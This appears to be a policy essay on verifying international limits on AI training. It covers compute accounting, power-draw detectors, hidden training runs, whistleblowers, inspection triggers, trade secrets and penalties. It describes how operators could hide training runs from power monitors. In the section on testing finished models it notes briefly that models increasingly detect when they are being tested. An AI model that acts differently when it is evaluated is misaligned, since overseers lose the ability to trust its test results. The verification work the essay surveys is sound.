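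The balance resembles material accountancy for plutonium and, like it, is less effective at large sites. The 40% is an estimate. If the chips ran at 35%, they performed just under 0.9 × 10²⁴ operations, and none are unaccounted for. A single run at the threshold of 10²² operations would take this cluster about seven hours and make up 1% of its monthly total, so inspectors would need to know that total to better than 1% to notice the run.

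Declared totals can also be wrong, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory and a declaration may not count the repeats. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a run declared as 10²⁵ FLOP in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. At that ratio, the declared 0.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP becomes 1.35 × 10²⁴, more than the cluster's estimated output. A regulator would have to define which operations count and apply that definition to both the declaration and the estimate.

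An independent power meter could help inspectors detect hidden work, since every operation uses energy. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, expected energy readings to reveal perhaps only large violations. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the problem on A100 chips. The energy needed for one operation varies so much that, under a deliberately cautious worst-case bound, an inspector with only a meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. When the inspector also had other powers, such as rerunning the declared work, the figure fell to 0.059. If that carried over to the 1,000 H100s, the inspector still couldn't exclude about 1.5 × 10²³ operations a month, or fifteen times the threshold.

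Meters are better at showing that a cluster is training a model than at showing how much training it is doing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a data centre's power use and detected at least 96% of training runs that operators did not try to hide, with a false alarm rate of 1%. Operators could hide runs from the detector, but in small trials the most effective method required 93–267% more computation to reach the same result. Nobody has yet repeated this with measurements from a real data centre.

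Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, did use real hardware, though only one chip. He recorded the electric current while the chip was idle or running a model, then watched for anything that looked different. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The method depends on an honest recording at the start. At the same rate, separate monitors on 1,000 chips would raise

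1,000 × 24 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 2,700 false alarms a day

so inspectors would have to look for patterns across many chips.

These detectors suit an agreement that bans training on certain chips. They would be less useful for a tool-only rule, which lets developers train but leaves what they train on in dispute. Agentic training also involves much ordinary model use, because the model has to generate the rollouts. Current probes can't distinguish a rollout in Purchasing Desk from a customer's request to pay an invoice.

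### Small undeclared clusters

None of these checks work on a cluster that the authority does not know about, and researchers can do important work on small clusters. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 advances in training methods used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible under a cap of eight H100s, or under a cap on total operations equal to the number used to train GPT-2. The original transformer experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and nine of the 36 advances needed a negligible amount.

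Scher calls a cluster of eight H100s "effectively undetectable". At 40% of rated speed, such a cluster would reach the 10²² threshold in

10²² ÷ (8 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 3.2 million seconds, or 37 days

It would take a year to reach 10²³, so inspectors could not rely on technical means to enforce the lower threshold against someone who ignores it. The lower threshold would still bind companies that want to stay within the law, and a missed run does more harm at the higher one.

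Barnett's figures are only indirect evidence about environments, because he studied only the text-prediction stage. He also studied only published successes, so the true amount of computation, including failed attempts, was higher. But researchers short of chips would probably find experiments that need less computation. The computation behind new methods was growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continues, the typical advance in 2028 will involve about 1,000 H100s, which are much harder to overlook. Scher adds that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, so a hidden group would need a larger cluster to test its inventions as well as to use them.

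### Testing the finished model

Tests of the finished model can raise questions about a declaration, as road tests did about Volkswagen's cars. But an unexpected skill does not prove that the developer omitted an environment, because the skill may have carried over from other training. Nobody can yet reliably predict what abilities a training run should produce, and models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Scher concludes that test results can at most show that further investigation is needed.

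A more specific test looks for traces of particular tasks. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compares a released model with an earlier version to judge whether given prompts were used in its reinforcement learning. An inspector could try this with an environment that the developer bought from a start-up but did not declare. The trace is weak if the model could already do the task well before this training, because it had little to learn. The inspector also needs a copy of the prompts, so the method can only check environments that the inspector already suspects were used.

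### Interviews and whistleblowers

Suspicions about a declaration often arise from what people tell inspectors, as happened in Syria once former members of the weapons programme could talk. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower schemes the easiest checks to introduce, since neither requires new technology. How well these checks work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

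As a rough illustration, suppose each person who knows about an undeclared environment has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 50 such people, the chance of at least one report is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

With five people it is about 10%. Commissioned environments involve designers, contractors and sellers, which helps the authority. A developer that has AI agents build its environments needs far fewer people, so this source of evidence may shrink.

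Rewards could make people more likely to report violations. According to Scher, the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. In one case described by Wasil and colleagues, three people reported that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. The bank settled for $415 million, and the three received $83 million. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which would matter most where the government is hiding something.

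Some employers might stop staff from contacting the authority. Wasil and colleagues therefore propose regular interviews, which would let employees talk without having to approach anyone. Scher suggests an easier measure, in which at least five employees from different divisions sign a statement that the company is doing no forbidden work. He takes the idea from American accounting law, under which chief executives personally certify their companies' financial reports and can face criminal charges if they lie. He thinks such statements would do little against a highly competent adversary. They would at least make it harder for managers to claim that nobody told them about an environment.

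### Triggers instead of accusations

Someone has to decide when a gap in the balance or an odd test result justifies a visit. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a visit to an undeclared site requires one state to accuse another, and no state has been willing to do so. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, Uppsala University, June 2026) argues that the evidence should trigger the inspection automatically.

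One study examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Under one such treaty, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years and watched every truck that left. Treaties with many members used inspectors from an international organisation 47.4% of the time, compared with 4.9% for two-party treaties. These organisations also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors, eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

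The three authors base their design for an AI treaty on this evidence. The treaty would rely first on continuous monitoring of electricity, chip exports and cloud computing, with site visits as a backstop. An unexplained anomaly in computing would automatically allow a challenge inspection. The treaty figures support the choice of an international inspectorate, although they show only what states agreed to, not whether those measures caught any violators. They offer less support for automatic triggers, which the authors justify mainly on the grounds that states have failed to use challenge inspections.

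The case for triggers is still good. An accuser may have to reveal secret intelligence, whereas a trigger relies on a meter that everyone already knows about. If any unexplained gap above 10% of a cluster's monthly computation led to a visit, the 1,000-chip developer, with a gap of 12%, could not complain that a rival had singled it out. But a trigger can't force a state to admit inspectors, as the IAEA found in North Korea, and it doesn't work for a cluster that has no meter.

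False alarms would also take up inspectors' time. If an authority checked 400 clusters every month and 1% of the checks wrongly showed an anomaly, it would have

400 × 12 × 0.01 = 48 false alarms a year

which is manageable beside the 200 industry inspections that the OPCW carried out in 2024. Not every alarm has to lead straight to a visit, either. Baker and colleagues set out a series of increasingly costly responses: the authority could ask for an explanation, investigate the specific point, apply more intrusive checks at that site, order a temporary pause of the cluster or impose a partial penalty.

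### Trade secrets

The strongest checks require access to the most sensitive material. Choi and colleagues' method requires the data, the code and the weights, which together are most of what an AI company owns. Managed access at a chemical plant lets inspectors look at the outside of a vessel, but an inspector judging what an environment rewards needs to see the prompt and the grader.

One solution is to have a computer, rather than an inspector, read the records. The developer would load them onto a secure cluster that both sides have examined, and only a pass or fail result would leave it. Baker and colleagues also describe chips that can run an agreed program on encrypted data without exposing it. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology non-profit. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break into current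 versions.

In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, devices that nobody has built yet would sit on a data centre's outside connections and hash everything that enters or leaves. The inspector would receive only the hashes, and the developer could watch the same line to check that nothing else got through. Later the inspector could pick some hashes and have the developer submit the matching data to a secure facility. The design does not rely on any processor that both sides have to trust. It would make it hard to get the results of hidden work out of the building, though it would not prevent the work.

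A pass or fail result resolves little if the two sides disagree about the rule. Software could confirm that a developer trained on Purchasing Desk and 49 other declared templates, but someone would have to judge whether those 50 together amount to training a general agent. A company that fails will also want a person to explain why.

### Who would do the inspecting

People able to make that judgement are expensive. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI earn perhaps $500,000 to $3 million. Fifty specialists at the bottom of the engineers' range would cost $25 million a year, which is large compared with the OPCW's entire budget of €83 million.

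An inspectorate would need fewer than fifty people who can assess unfamiliar training methods, because accountants could follow payments to the companies that sell environments, forensic specialists could check hashes and restore sandboxes, and software could sort through the logs. Those few would have to come from the industry, and many would go back to it, so the authority would need rules on what work they may do afterwards. It should also avoid a seven-year limit on service like the OPCW's, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues say already makes that organisation lose expertise. They expect AI inspection procedures to need constant revision because the technology changes every 6 to 24 months, and experienced staff would be best placed to revise them.

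### Penalties

Most errors in a declaration will be innocent. Clerical mistakes are already common in chemical declarations, and AI developers change their environments far more often than chemical companies change their products. Fining every mistake would encourage developers to declare as little as they could. It would be better to let them correct errors freely and reserve serious penalties for deliberate omissions, false statements and destroyed records. The penalty for destroying a log has to be roughly the same as the penalty for the violation it might have revealed, or developers would have an incentive to destroy incriminating logs.

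For deliberate violations, the size of the penalty depends on the odds of detection. If a company expects to gain $200 million from undeclared training and thinks there is a one-in-five chance that inspectors will find out, a fine deters it only above

$200 million ÷ 0.2 = $1 billion

The threat of fines did not deter Volkswagen from cheating on emissions tests. Criminal liability for the managers who sign the declaration might work better, because they would have to serve any prison sentence themselves.

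Baker and colleagues list ways one state could respond to another's violation, from sanctions and export controls to ending its own compliance and, at the extreme, military attack. All of them hurt the state that uses them. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, so inspectors would not have to prove what they were kept from seeing. It may be unclear whom to punish when a developer rents its chips. They suggest requiring cloud companies and host governments to report violations they could reasonably have noticed, so that any that stay silent share the blame.
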